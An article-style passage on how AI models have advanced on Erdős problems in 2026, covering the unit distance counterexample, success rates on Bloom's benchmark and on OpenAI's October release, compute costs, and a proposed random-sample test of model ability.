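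### The median problem since January

Tao ended his January post by saying that the successes so far were "not yet a harbinger" that the median Erdős problem was anywhere within reach of these tools. The median problem is the one in the middle if you sort the open problems by difficulty. The evidence supported this for the models of that month. A model that could solve everything up to the median would solve about half of the problems it tried, but the actual rate was about one in fifty.

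The first sign that this was changing came four months later with the unit distance problem, which is much harder than the median problem. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A 10 × 10 grid with spacing 1 has 100 points and 180 such pairs, or nearly two per point. A finer grid can have more pairs per point. With spacing 1/5, two points are 1 apart if they are 5 steps apart along a row or column, or 3 steps apart in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, so a large grid has almost six pairs per point. With spacing 1/65, it has almost eighteen.

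You can make this number as large as you like by choosing ever finer grids, but it grows extremely slowly compared with n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI announced a counterexample on 20 May 2026, and human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that July, called the model's work "definitely an intimidating construction".

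According to OpenAI, the proof came from a general-purpose model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. The result is therefore one success from a larger set of attempts, and it doesn't show how AI does on a typical problem. But it does rule out the idea that AI can solve only neglected problems. Adamczewski and Bloom name two more well-studied problems that AI had solved by August, #146 and #183, and call the three solutions a watershed. Bloom's rough estimate, which Epoch AI published with the benchmark, was that AI had by then solved three to five problems as hard and interesting as the 68 on his list.

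The page that tracks solutions to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved by 29 October, including the five solved by GPT-6 Astra. The page includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and with no limit on cost or the number of attempts. So the 25% isn't an improvement on the 3%, and no model has scored 25% under the benchmark's rules. Solving 17 in less than three months is still remarkable, since the list contains the hardest problems Bloom could find.

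Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from all over mathematics, and this time it also reported how many problems the model had tried. The total was about 4,000, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, so the model got results on about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate for complete solutions is closer to 6%. Both rates are well below the 45% in one of the company's earlier announcements, but these were major problems, including 90 from a list of 500 that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

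By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, and 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. The company published its prompts for only ten of the results.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing time for a result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This figure leaves out the failures. If each of the roughly 3,600 unsuccessful problems took as long as a successful one, the total computing time was about 32 hours per result. OpenAI says the most famous result, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure.

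Bloom's website shows slower progress. In late January it listed 483 of 1,179 problems as solved, which left 696 open. By 17 October the number of resolved problems was 576. Even if all 93 newly resolved problems had been open in January, and even if AI had solved every one, that would be 13% of the 696, while passing the median would require half. But new results take time to appear in the website's count, which probably didn't yet include everything in OpenAI's release from eleven days earlier. Most people also hadn't been able to try the strongest model, which OpenAI hadn't yet made public.

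The two measures conflict, and the benchmark seems to be the better guide to what AI can do. Its problems are almost certainly harder than the median, since Bloom chose them from the top of the list. If a quarter of them have been solved, mostly by AI, then the best models can very likely solve the median problem, and Tao's remark is out of date.

A problem can be "within reach" without being solved at the first attempt, though, and the data so far don't give a success rate for current models on ordinary Erdős problems. Somebody could measure it by drawing 50 of the open problems at random, giving a current model one attempt at each with a budget of $300, and publishing all 50 outcomes. This would cost at most $15,000.
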